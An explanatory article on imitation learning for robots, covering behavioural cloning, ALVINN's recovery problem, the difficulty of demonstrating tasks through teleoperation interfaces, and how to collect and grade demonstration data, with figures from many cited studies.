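# Imitation learning from expert demonstrations, and its limits where behaviour is hard to demonstrate

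## What imitation learning is and what it assumes

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to act by copying recorded examples of an expert, which may be a person or another program, at work. Engineers use these methods for robots and self-driving cars, and language models learn in a similar way when they are trained to reproduce example answers. Some papers call the field learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

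The main reason to train a system by imitation is that a task is often easier to show than to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of robotic grasping, which is simple to demonstrate but awkward to capture in a scoring formula. Another example, from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), is how firmly to hold a wet cup.

### The vocabulary, on a robot that folds shirts

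*Unfolding Robotics* (2026) documents a two-armed robot, built by the AI company Hugging Face to fold T-shirts, that illustrates the basic terms of imitation learning. Its recordings run at thirty frames a second, and each frame pairs an observation with an action. The observation consists of the current joint angles and pictures from three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. The action is sixteen numbers, which set targets for the seven joints and the gripper on each arm. A *policy* is the rule that takes in the observation and outputs what to do next. In this robot, the policy is a large neural network.

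A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert doing the task once, as a sequence of observations and actions. Hugging Face's operators recorded 5,688 demonstrations, about 131 hours in all, by *teleoperation*, which means driving the robot through a controller. They moved a pair of small arms by hand, and the robot's arms followed. A *rollout* is one attempt at the task by the trained policy on its own. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of decisions in one attempt. Hugging Face's demonstrations contain 14.1 million frames, or roughly 2,500 per shirt, so H is about 2,500 for a policy that makes one decision per frame and smaller for one that commits to several actions at a time.

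A *reward* is a number that scores what happened. Hugging Face's evaluators watched videos of rollouts and gave ten points for each completed fold, which could serve as a reward. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) improves a policy by having the system try actions and shift towards those that brought more reward. Hugging Face decided against using RL from scratch to fold shirts because a real robot would need too many attempts at such a long task, and simulators do not accurately reproduce how fabric crumples and slides.

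An imitation learner never sees the reward. In Foster and colleagues' formulation, the goal is still to keep the gap J(expert) − J(learner) small, where J(π) is the average total reward a policy π earns per attempt. The expert can be any policy, good or bad, so a learner that faithfully copies someone who folds clumsily has met this goal.

### Behavioural cloning and its relatives

The simplest method, and the most widely used, is *behavioural cloning*. It pools the frames of all the demonstrations into N pairs of an observation o and the expert's action a, and treats them as an ordinary supervised-learning dataset, just as one would treat photographs with captions. The policy has adjustable parameters θ and assigns a probability to each action it might take. Training looks for the parameters that make the expert's actions most probable on average:

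$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

The logarithm heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a very low probability. A policy that gave the action a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 on that frame, and one that gave it 0.01 scores −4.6. Joint angles vary continuously, so for a robot arm the probability becomes a probability density. If the policy predicts a bell curve of fixed width around one action, maximising the log-density is equivalent to minimising the squared distance between the predicted action and the expert's. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which also covers T-shirt folding, states the objective as squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy (the negative log-probability) for discrete ones.

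Imitation error is averaged over frames that the expert produced. It doesn't measure whether the shirt ends up folded, or how the policy handles the situations it reaches when acting on its own. *Physical AI* therefore warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in a rollout, because small errors can lead to unfamiliar situations, where the policy makes larger errors.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same demonstrations as cloning, but looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. RL can then train a policy on that reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that the problem has no unique answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well.

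*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced *adversarial imitation*, in which the policy acts in the environment while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Training rewards the policy for being hard to tell from the expert, which pushes it to visit the same states and take the same actions about as often as the expert does.

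Cloning needs no such practice, only the recordings.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

The weakness of relying on recordings alone showed up early. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van, the Navlab, at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes how a program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes for training and supplied for each the curve that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The scenes showed the road from many positions and angles, so the training set already contained off-centre views. This version copied no human driver, although later work such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites it as the origin of behavioural cloning. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at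 half a metre per second.

Pomerleau already hoped to train on a person's driving instead, but foresaw that the network would need examples of getting back to the centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving. For the next version, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) trained the network to take the live camera picture, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, and output the direction in which a person was steering. This is behavioural cloning in the modern sense, and it had the difficulty Pomerleau had foreseen. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contain no view from the road's edge and no steering command that leads back from it, yet the network will sometimes drift there when it drives.

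Pomerleau used software to simulate the van being off-centre, instead of asking the driver to swerve. The software shifted each camera picture seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, to produce fourteen extra pictures of what the camera would have seen from those positions. It moved nearby pixels more than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and it corrected the steering command for each picture. In a version that also rotated the pictures, which Pomerleau described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the correct command was the one that would bring the displaced van back to the point the driver had been steering towards.

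A second problem was that on a long straight stretch, the network would lose its ability to take curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 images, and each new batch of fifteen replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five others at random. The random replacements removed examples of the driver's momentary steering errors. After about five minutes of training on human driving at four miles an hour, the network could steer at up to twenty miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on.

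The shifted pictures worked because they were easy to generate. The camera's position was known, so perspective geometry gave the new view, and a one-line steering model gave the right response. No comparably simple formula gives the picture of a shirt that has half slipped out of a gripper, or the sixteen-number action that would recover it. Someone usually has to produce such examples on the robot.

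The demonstrations also needed to vary in more than the driver's position. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network learned to drive well in one direction but swerved from side to side on the way back. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that the network had learned to steer mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left. The human demonstrations were good, but they were equally consistent with following the road and with keeping the ditch on the right.

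### What cloning takes for granted

Cloning assumes that the expert can do the task, can do it through the recording interface, sees no more than the learner sees, and visits the situations the learner will meet.

If the expert does the task badly, the policy learns to do it badly, because the objective gives a fumbled grasp the same weight as a clean one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation learners are not generally meant to outperform their experts, although some methods try to. In Chen and colleagues' shirt-folding tests, plain cloning, which weights all recorded moments equally, succeeded in 8% of attempts from a flat shirt and in none from a crumpled one. Giving more weight to the moments in which the folding advanced raised those rates to 83% and 67%.

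Someone who is good at a task may still be bad at demonstrating it through a robot's controls. Almost any adult can fold a T-shirt, but Hugging Face found that operators had to learn to do it with two robot arms. Their first recordings were slow and full of failed attempts, and improved over hours of practice. The team also replaced full-size control arms with lighter ones that had less inertia, and a strap that fixed the operator's wrist to the control arm made precise rotation possible. In a cloth-folding experiment in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), the operator was "not adept at teleoperated cloth manipulation", and half of the 150 training episodes ran out of time.

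A policy may be unable to match an expert who sees more than it does, because it has to choose from its own observations. Suppose an operator looks at the table directly and reaches left or right depending on where a seam lies, while a sleeve hides the seam from the robot's cameras. If the seam is equally often on either side, the policy can do no better than give each direction a probability of one half. Its score on those frames is then −0.69, and more demonstrations cannot raise it. The review *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) describes a real case in patient scheduling. An expert program that knows which patients will arrive later almost never turns away an urgent one, but the learner lacks that knowledge and cannot match the expert, however well it learns. *RAIL* (2026), which concerns teachers with privileged information, calls this shortfall the "irreducible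 imitation gap".

A learner can safely see less than the expert as long as what it misses does not affect what the expert does. ALVINN's human driver saw much more than the 960 grey pixels given to the network, but those pixels were enough for following a road. Hugging Face's robot has no sense of touch, but its wrist cameras show whether the cloth slips.

ALVINN's driver broke the last assumption, about coverage, by driving well. The situations in the demonstrations differed from those the policy meets when it acts, a mismatch called *distribution shift*. More demonstrations help up to a point. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, trained a clothes-folding policy on growing amounts of expert data. It succeeded in 34% of attempts after 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% after 120, but 82% after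 160. They attribute the remaining failures to states that the policy reaches only in its own rollouts, which more expert recordings cannot supply. A plateau on one task is weak evidence for that explanation by itself. In a separate run, human corrections recorded while the policy was acting raised success from 58% to 93%, which gives the explanation some support.

### Doing, showing and recognising

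These assumptions separate three abilities that people usually group together as "knowing how" to do a task. The first is doing the task oneself, the second is demonstrating it through observations the machine could have had and actions it could have taken, and the third is recognising when somebody or something else has done it. With shirts, most people have the first and third abilities, and can acquire the second by practising with a decent pair of control arms.

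For other behaviours, people can recognise success but cannot demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wrote that imitation and inverse RL are "not directly applicable" to behaviours that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. A better interface or a program acting as expert may still supply demonstrations. Even without them, a person watching a simulated one-legged robot can tell a backflip from a fall without knowing which forces its joints should apply. Christiano and colleagues used that ability by asking people which of two short clips they preferred and fitting a reward to the answers. Behavioural cloning cannot use these preferences because its objective needs an expert action for every observation, and a preference between two clips does not contain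 one.

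## Deciding whether people can demonstrate the behaviour

Before recording a dataset, a team can ask a few people to do the task by hand and then through the robot's controls. If they succeed by hand but fail through the robot, a better interface or more practice may be enough. If they succeed both ways but take ten times as long through the robot, they can supply demonstrations, but each one will be slow to record and a cloned policy will copy the slow pace. If nobody succeeds by hand, the controls would have to give people an ability they lack, or the training would have to use something other than human demonstrations.

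### Bare hands against teleoperation

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, using ten household tasks and forty attempts per task and method. They tested three existing interfaces for controlling a robot with two seven-joint arms. With GELLO, the operator moves a small copy of the robot's arm and the robot follows. FACTR works the same way, but motors in the small arm let the operator feel when the robot meets resistance. The third is a virtual-reality interface. The times in this selection are averages over successful attempts.

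| Task | Bare hands | FACTR | GELLO | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 22 s | 198 s | 179 s | 234 s |
| Taking out and uncapping a pen | 7 s | 36 s | 42 s | 52 s |
| Handing over a cup | 8 s | 77 s | 89 s | 98 s |
| Scooping rice | 11 s | 48 s | 52 s | 74 s |
| Successes over all ten tasks | 397 of 400 | 360 of 400 | 328 of 400 | 309 of 400 |

Across the ten tasks, teleoperation took between 4 and 17 times as long as using bare hands. The success rate fell much less, from 99% to between 77% and 90%. Collecting a usable demonstration takes longer than these times, because they leave out failed attempts. Inexperience doesn't explain the gap, at least for virtual reality, where the three operators each had more than three months of teleoperation experience.

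In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators took 2.57 times as long by teleoperation for simple picking and placing, and up to 5.33 times as long for jobs that need both hands and delicate force, such as clearing a table or folding clothes. *DexViTac* (2026) reports that a demonstration took an average of 13.1 seconds with natural hands and 112.3 seconds by teleoperation.

In most such comparisons the robot's gripper also replaces the human hand, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the controls. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having the robot hold the same surgical instrument that people held by hand. Sixteen participants (three retinal surgeons, six trainee eye doctors and seven novices) steered its tip to five targets inside a model eye. All reached every target both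 ways in the main trials, but by the fourth trial the median time was 37.2 seconds by hand and 111.0 seconds through the robot.

Much of that difference came from the speed limit of the robot's joints, which was 1.5 degrees a second, while people aiming by hand peaked at 14.4. Practice still reduced completion time with the robot by about 27 seconds per trial, and the improvement had not levelled off after four trials. But the gaps in tip speed and range of movement, which depend on the robot's limits, did not detectably shrink. A team can easily run the same test over a few sessions to separate problems of operator skill, which improve with practice, from those that stay flat and probably need new hardware.

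### A body unlike the operator's

How hard a robot is to demonstrate on depends more on whether its joints correspond to the operator's than on how many it has. Li (2025), in *Towards Dexterous Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Experts*, notes that the usual small control arms track only one finger movement, to open and close the gripper, while a human hand has more than twenty. Virtual-reality headsets track the whole hand, but Li found their wrist tracking jittery and their finger tracking inaccurate. Li's system combines motion-capture gloves with small control arms. A person can use it to pour, hammer and pick things up with chopsticks, controlling two robot arms and two many-fingered hands with over fifty joints in all. The one-legged robot in the previous section has far fewer joints, but it is hard to demonstrate on because no part of a person's body moves like it.

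Whole-body humanoid tasks lie in between, because the robot is shaped roughly like a person but is awkward to control. In *HuMI* (2026), experienced users had fifteen minutes to record demonstrations of drawing a sword from its sheath. They produced 18 valid demonstrations by teleoperation and 60 by a method that records people without the robot. With equal demonstration time, the policy trained on the robot-free recordings succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 50% for the policy trained on teleoperation. People could evidently perform the task, and much of the difficulty lay in performing it through the humanoid.

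### Expert operators on an unfamiliar robot

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and a policy transfer skill from one robot to another. The policy, π0.7, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained it on data from many robots, with labels for the quality of each recording. The data included laundry folding, mostly on light two-armed robots, but never on a pair of UR5e arms. These are heavy industrial arms with a lot of inertia, and the team found them harder to teleoperate and less suitable for precise grasps.

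To compare the model with people, the company recruited ten operators from the most experienced 2% of its staff, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation across all robots. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, starting from a flat shirt, with the same time limit and scoring as the model. An attempt counted as a success only if it earned all six points, three for completing the folds and three for the quality of the result.

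The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and the model in 80%. The operators' lead was larger on average progress through the task, at 90.9% against 85.6%. A second network helped the model by generating pictures of what the cloth and grippers should look like a few seconds later.

The result is good evidence that people can demonstrate a skill on a robot that is easy to control and a policy can then use it on one that is harder to control. The policy also adapted how it grasped the cloth. Operators of the light robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas the policy grasped vertically with the UR5e, which suits the way those arms are mounted. A team whose robot is hard to control could therefore consider recording demonstrations on a different one.

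The comparison doesn't show that the model folds as well as a person who knows the UR5e. The operators were on their first three attempts, and people improve quickly at this stage, as the eye-surgery study shows. However, the robot itself may not have been new to all of them, since the paper also charts their earlier hours on the UR5e. With only thirty attempts, a success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%. (The reported 80.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of thirty, so some detail of the count is missing.) The model also learned from demonstrations of folding, given by people who had folded laundry using other robots.

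Ai and colleagues put success at 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, compared with more than 90% on many familiar tasks. Transfer may be enough to get started on a new robot, but a team that needs higher reliability will probably still want data from that robot.

### An interface that blocks the movement

Sometimes the person and the robot can both make a movement that the controls don't allow. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, give the example of a joystick that moves an arm only in a flat plane. Other joysticks make the operator switch between modes, which breaks one smooth reach into separate segments. A policy cloned from such demonstrations reproduces these indirect paths. On a real arm, it took ten times as long as a policy trained by a method that looks for shorter paths than the demonstrated ones.

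The device in the eye-surgery study had this problem too. Operators held a button to aim the instrument and released it to push the instrument deeper, so they could not do both at once. Participants made a median of 58 movements with the device, compared with 16.5 by hand. They pressed and released the button 29 times per trial, although five targets required only five to ten switches. Hoxha and colleagues therefore attribute perhaps a third of the switching to the design of the controls, and suggest that hesitation or fine repositioning explains the rest. Redesigning the button would help, but probably not enough to close the gap with working by hand.

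The choice of interface can determine whether a dataset is feasible. *DexDirect* (2026) compared three ways of controlling a robot arm and hand for the same amount of time. Guiding the arm physically yielded 481 successful demonstrations, a phone-based system called TeleDex yielded 151, and AnyTeleop, which tracks the operator's hand with a camera, yielded 28. With AnyTeleop, participants never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type on a keyboard. Someone who had tried only that system might have concluded that people could not demonstrate these tasks. Although TeleDex yielded fewer demonstrations than physical guidance, users in *TeleDex* (2026) picked up objects and opened drawers faster with it than with a computer keyboard or a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists.

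### Teaching an arm from a computer keyboard

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, asked fifteen people to use a computer keyboard to teach a Fetch robot to reach a goal with its seven-joint arm while avoiding a block and keeping the arm low over the table. Six participants had worked with robots before, and everyone had time to get used to the controls.

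Each participant taught the robot in two ways, and the order varied. In one, they drove the arm through five demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward from them. In the other, they gave one demonstration and then answered fifteen questions about which of the offered movements they preferred. The team chose these numbers so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with both methods. The robot then learned in simulation to maximise the reward from each method, and participants watched the results on the real arm in a new layout.

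Participants judged that the robot taught partly through comparisons did the task better, and they said they would rather use that system again. For both ratings, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if people had no real preference (p = 0.0201). Several people complained about controlling the arm. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot," and another asked for an easier controller. However, participants did not rate the comparison system as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Each comparison question took about 45 seconds to generate, which annoyed several people, and one found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out.

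Poor control only partly explains why demonstrations did badly. In several cases the inferred reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. When one test layout placed the block closer to the robot than it had been in training, the arm did not reach for the goal at all. Palan and colleagues expected more varied training layouts and better-designed reward features to fix this, and neither would require more skilled operators. Participants also used only the keyboard, so the study cannot separate the difficulty of that interface from the difficulty of demonstrating in general.

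*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) reports the same fifteen-person study and the same complaints, so the two papers are not independent confirmation. Its additional experiments, with fifteen people in simulation and twelve on the Fetch robot, compared two ways of choosing the questions. People found questions significantly easier to answer when the method took into account how uncertain they would be about the answer. Comparisons can replace difficult demonstrations only if people can tell the options apart.

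### Missing touch, missing force and delay

A person inserting a key by hand can feel it catch on the edge of the lock, but most teleoperation interfaces don't convey contact, so the operator has to judge it from images. In *MimicTouch* (2023), people inserting an object produced usable demonstrations in 20 of 52 attempts with a SpaceMouse, and in 20 of 24 when they used their own hands while sensors recorded what they touched. In *HapCompass* (2026), operators using a device that gave them directional touch cues inserted a key in every attempt, compared with 63.2% of attempts in the baseline condition.

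Operators who can't feel the forces on a robot's hand can give better demonstrations when a display shows them those forces. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), an operator assembling gears with only the headset's images succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts, which took 75 minutes. When the display also showed force and touch readings, 93 of 100 attempts succeeded, in 65 minutes. Operators still could not reliably turn an object within the robot's fingers by ordinary teleoperation, although people do this routinely with their own hands, so the team trained an automated helper to do that part.

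Even with force feedback, operators in the ten-task comparison were several times slower than with their own hands. They finished nine of the tasks 6% to 21% faster with FACTR, which conveys force, than with GELLO, which does not, and they succeeded more often. Force may account for only part of this modest gain, because FACTR also compensates for the weight of the control arm. Force feedback helps more when the robot must keep pressing on something. *FACTR* (2025) tested tasks such as lifting a box between two arms, and reports a 64.7% higher completion rate and 37.4% less time than with a control arm that had no motors. Without feedback, the robot often lost contact with the object.

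Adding touch feedback can also slow people down. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), fingertip feedback raised nine participants' success rate on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points, but four tasks took longer. Handing an object from one hand to the other took 40% longer. For some tasks, touch feedback makes little difference. *Echo* (2025) found that its force-feedback system worked about as well as virtual reality for folding fabric, but clearly better for inserting a USB plug.

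Delay is a separate problem, and it affects brief actions most. In the typing task of *DexDirect*, the robot responded late under AnyTeleop, and participants struggled to press and release a key in time. An operator can compensate for delay by moving and then waiting for the robot when folding a towel, but not when tapping a key.

### More precise, faster or stronger than a person

Some eye surgery requires more precision than an unaided hand can reliably manage. A surgeon's hand trembles by 100 to 200 micrometres, while the veins of the retina are only about 100 micrometres across, and some injections require holding a needle within tens of micrometres of the retina's surface. Controls that scale down the surgeon's movements can close this gap. Hoxha and colleagues set their device to turn the instrument one degree for every three degrees the handle turned. They calculate that tremor at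 the tip would average 1.55 micrometres, compared with 38 reported for surgery by hand. The lower figure is a projection from the handle's movements, and the five-target task was too easy to show whether people became more accurate.

Scaling time is harder. An operator can fold a towel slowly because it stays put, but has to catch a falling cup at full speed. When a task requires reactions faster than a person's, a program may be able to act as the expert. Li used motion planners, programs that search for a path around obstacles. They find good paths but need a full description of the surroundings and are often too slow to run live. Li trained a network on the planners' solutions, then refined it with further training, and it could respond quickly in cluttered or changing scenes.

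Strength is usually less of an obstacle, since the robot's motors do the lifting. The operator still has to judge how hard to push, which is difficult without force feedback.

### Long and tiring tasks

A person may be able to demonstrate a task once but not two hundred times. In *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), a planning program did the routine parts of each task and a person did the difficult ones. Collecting 200 demonstrations for each of nine task variants took about 322 minutes, compared with 655 by conventional teleoperation. The team estimated several of the conventional times from ten demonstrations because recording all of them would have taken too long. The figures measure time rather than fatigue, but they show how much of an operator's work a program can take over.

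There is little direct evidence on fatigue. Zhou and colleagues scheduled breaks to prevent it. In the eye-surgery study, it may have affected the last trial, but participants also wore measuring gloves in that trial. A team can check for fatigue by comparing success rates at the start and end of a session.

For long tasks made up of familiar steps, a person can give instructions instead of driving the robot. Ai and colleagues talked the model π0.7 through kitchen jobs lasting up to five minutes, such as loading an air fryer, with commands like "pick up the sweet potato". They then trained a second policy to issue those commands, and the robot did roughly as well without the person. Giving instructions works only if the model can already carry out the individual steps.

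### Skills that no person has

Practice and better controls cannot help when nobody has the skill to demonstrate, as with the one-legged robot's backflip. Before ruling out demonstrations, a team should check whether a planner or another program can produce the behaviour, perhaps slowly or with information the robot will lack. If so, cloning may still be possible. Otherwise, training has to use a measured reward or people's judgements of what the robot did.

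### Choosing a remedy

Few of these studies followed operators for more than a handful of attempts, so the evidence for practice is weaker than the evidence for better interfaces, and the entries under practice are more tentative.

| Difficulty | Better interface | More practice | Different training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body unlike the operator's | Yes, if the joints can correspond | Yes, on an unfamiliar robot | If no part of the body corresponds |
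| Controls that block a movement | Yes | Little | If the controls cannot change |
| Missing touch or force | Yes, for contact tasks | Some | For steps that still fail |
| Delay or a slow robot | Yes, or faster hardware | Some | For brief actions that still fail |
| Precision beyond a person's | Yes, by scaling movements down | Little | If scaling is not enough |
| Speed beyond a person's | Only if the task can wait | Little | Yes, unless a program can be the expert |
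| Strength beyond a person's | Yes, with force feedback | Some | Rarely |
| Long or tiring tasks | Yes, by automating routine parts | Some | Spoken instructions, if the steps are familiar |
| Skill that no person has | No | No | Yes, unless a program can be the expert |

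## Collecting demonstrations and judging their quality

Once a team knows that people can demonstrate a task, it has to choose how to record the demonstrations, how many to collect and how much to vary them. It then has to grade the recordings and decide which to train on.

### Choosing a recording method

Teleoperation is the usual choice because it records the same robot that will later run the policy. The training images come from that robot's cameras, and every recorded action is one it can carry out. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) calls this match the method's major benefit and says its biggest drawback is probably expense, since every hour of data needs a robot as well as a person. Potter also believes that only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training.

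In *kinesthetic teaching*, the operator guides the robot's arm through the task by hand. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, compared this with teleoperation by virtual-reality controller and by SpaceMouse. One person, who had practised all three methods equally, recorded 100 demonstrations with each method on each of three tasks. Kinesthetic teaching led to the best policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, but it did poorly at pressing the pump of a sanitiser bottle.

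The pump was a problem because hand guidance records the arm's positions but not its commands. To get the commands, the team had the robot replay the positions and used the remaining distance at each moment as the action. This works when the arm moves freely. But when a person presses a pump, the recorded position is only as far down as the pump went, and a robot aiming for that position may not push hard enough. The team therefore ran a second replay, adding the error from the first to the commands. This got the pump pressed but made the actions jerky.

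Guiding the arm by hand also makes its force readings useless for training, because the sensor picks up the person's push as well as the contact with the object. *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022) describes this as the method's major drawback, but the hand-guided motions in its tests were smoother and shorter, and participants rated the SpaceMouse about twice as laborious. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) also found hand guidance generally easier and more efficient than a joystick or hand gestures. Even so, most of the twelve participants in the study by Li and colleagues would choose teleoperation for a large dataset, because moving an arm by hand is tiring.

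A third option is a hand-held gripper with a camera, which lets a person record the task without a robot. *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents one that works like a pair of scissors, so the operator feels the forces on the object directly. The same gripper can also control a robot, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two methods. Three people new to robots recorded 17.8 successful demonstrations per ten minutes with the gripper alone and 8.4 when using it to control a robot.

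Each robot-free demonstration was less useful for training than a teleoperated one. Policies trained on 25 demonstrations per task succeeded in 70.5% of rollouts with teleoperated data and 42.0% with data from the gripper alone. At the rates above, 25 teleoperated demonstrations take about as long to record as 50 robot-free ones, which gave a success rate of 59.1%. The remaining gap is ten rollouts out of 88, which could be chance, but the faster method had no advantage for the same recording time. However, it needs no robot, and a policy trained on 25 robot-free recordings of opening a pouch also worked on a different make of arm with the same gripper and camera, in 68.2% of rollouts.

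In *ModPack* (2026), a policy trained on 221 demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers succeeded in 6 of 20 rollouts, while one trained on 102 teleoperated demonstrations succeeded in 12. The teleoperated policy also used torque readings, so the recording method may not explain the whole difference. *HuMI* reports the opposite result for a humanoid drawing a sword, probably because a whole humanoid is much harder to teleoperate than a pair of arms.

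Teams can combine teleoperation with robot-free recording. In *SuperSuit* (2026), policies trained only on robot-free recordings did much worse than those trained only on teleoperation, but policies trained on 10 teleoperated episodes and 100 robot-free ones came within one success in twenty of the teleoperation-only policies on each of three tasks. If that holds more widely, a team could record most of its data without the robot.

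Recording people doing a task with their own hands is faster than teleoperating a robot, but the videos contain no robot actions. Researchers have to infer those actions from the movement of a hand that may be very different from the robot's gripper. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on first-person videos of people, but they also used a large amount of robot data.

### How many demonstrations

The number of demonstrations a task needs depends heavily on the policy. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four common policies on one task, using a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The arm had thirty seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Cowling recorded the demonstrations by teleoperation and arranged them in sets of increasing size, each containing all the smaller ones.

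ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5, an earlier model from the company behind π0.7, are VLAs that had already trained on other robot data. The table gives successes out of total attempts.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/40 | 16/40 | 2/40 | 0/20 |
| 25 | 11/40 | 28/40 | 4/40 | 6/20 |
| 50 | 18/40 | 27/40 | 21/40 | 25/50 |
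| 100 | 37/40 | 30/40 | 14/40 | 6/30 |
| 200 | 35/40 | 29/40 | 15/40 | 12/30 |

Pretraining helped a lot when there was little data. With 100 demonstrations, which at 17 seconds each is less than half an hour of recording, ACT did at least as well as the pretrained π0.5, and its lead of seven successes is borderline evidence that it was better. In recordings of the attempts, ACT trained on 12 demonstrations usually closed the gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball more often but frequently lost it, and with 100 it rarely made either mistake.

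The flat part of the π0.5 column doesn't prove that more data had stopped helping, because Cowling trained each policy for a fixed number of steps. A model with 200 demonstrations was therefore trained on each frame about one-seventeenth as often as a model with 12. Shen and colleagues also trained π0.5, but on harder tasks and with more than three times as many training samples. Its success rate rose from 42.0% with 25 robot-free demonstrations to 59.1% with 50 and 78.4% with 100. Either the harder tasks or the longer training could explain why their model kept improving.

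How a team adapts a pretrained model can matter more than how much data it collects. When Cowling trained only 0.07% of the weights in π0.5, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts across all dataset sizes. With 16.7% of the weights trained, as in the table, it succeeded in 130 of 200.

Ten attempts are too few to compare two models. When Cowling retested the same model on the same ten ball positions, the score changed by two successes on average. A team that judges each new batch of demonstrations by ten attempts could easily mistake this noise for the effect of the data.

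### How varied the demonstrations should be

Two hundred demonstrations with the ball in the same place would teach a policy little about reaching for it elsewhere. Cowling placed the balls at random for each recording and tested only positions within the area the demonstrations covered. Cowling cites a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that for generalising to new rooms and objects, the number of different environments and objects matters more than the number of demonstrations in each.

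Ai and colleagues tested the effect of variety while holding the amount of data constant. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data with the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks that the company had not deliberately collected data for, such as spinning a desk fan, the first version did substantially worse, while the second still did well. A team that can collect another fifty demonstrations should therefore probably cover new positions, objects and rooms before repeating familiar ones.

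### Measuring quality

*Task success* is the easiest part of quality to check, but it isn't enough. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, observe that novices often complete a task with hesitant movements and repeated corrections. Their system therefore also tracks progress. Every 2.5 seconds, a vision-language model estimates from the camera images which step the robot is on. A robot halfway through the third of four steps has made 62.5% progress, and a sustained drop suggests the operator had to redo something.

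*Consistency* means that the operator does much the same thing in the same situation. Li and colleagues measured its opposite, the variance of the actions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\| a_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{NN}(i)} a_j\Big\|^2$$

For each frame i, the calculation finds NN(i), the K frames in which the arm's position was most similar, and measures how far the frame's action is from the average of theirs. Low variance is desirable because a policy may average conflicting actions into one that nobody demonstrated. But the calculation matches frames by the arm's position alone. If the operator correctly moves the arm left for a cup on the left and right for a cup on the right, it still counts this as inconsistency.

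*Smoothness* usually means low jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Narayanan and colleagues use this version:

$$\log\left(\frac{T^3}{v_{\max}^2}\int_0^T \|j(t)\|^2\,dt\right)$$

Here j is the jerk, T the duration and v_max the highest speed. The factor in front of the integral cancels the units, so the same motion gets the same score at half speed. Higher scores mean jerkier motion. Their system also measures the share of time in which the robot is nearly still, how often the gripper switches between open and closed, and how often the commands come close to their limits. It combines these measures into a single score from 0 to 10.

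The system can advise the operator right after an episode, which wastes less effort than finding out weeks later that the data are poor. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received this feedback improved faster than the other two. Because only one person received it, the difference may be due to individual variation rather than the feedback.

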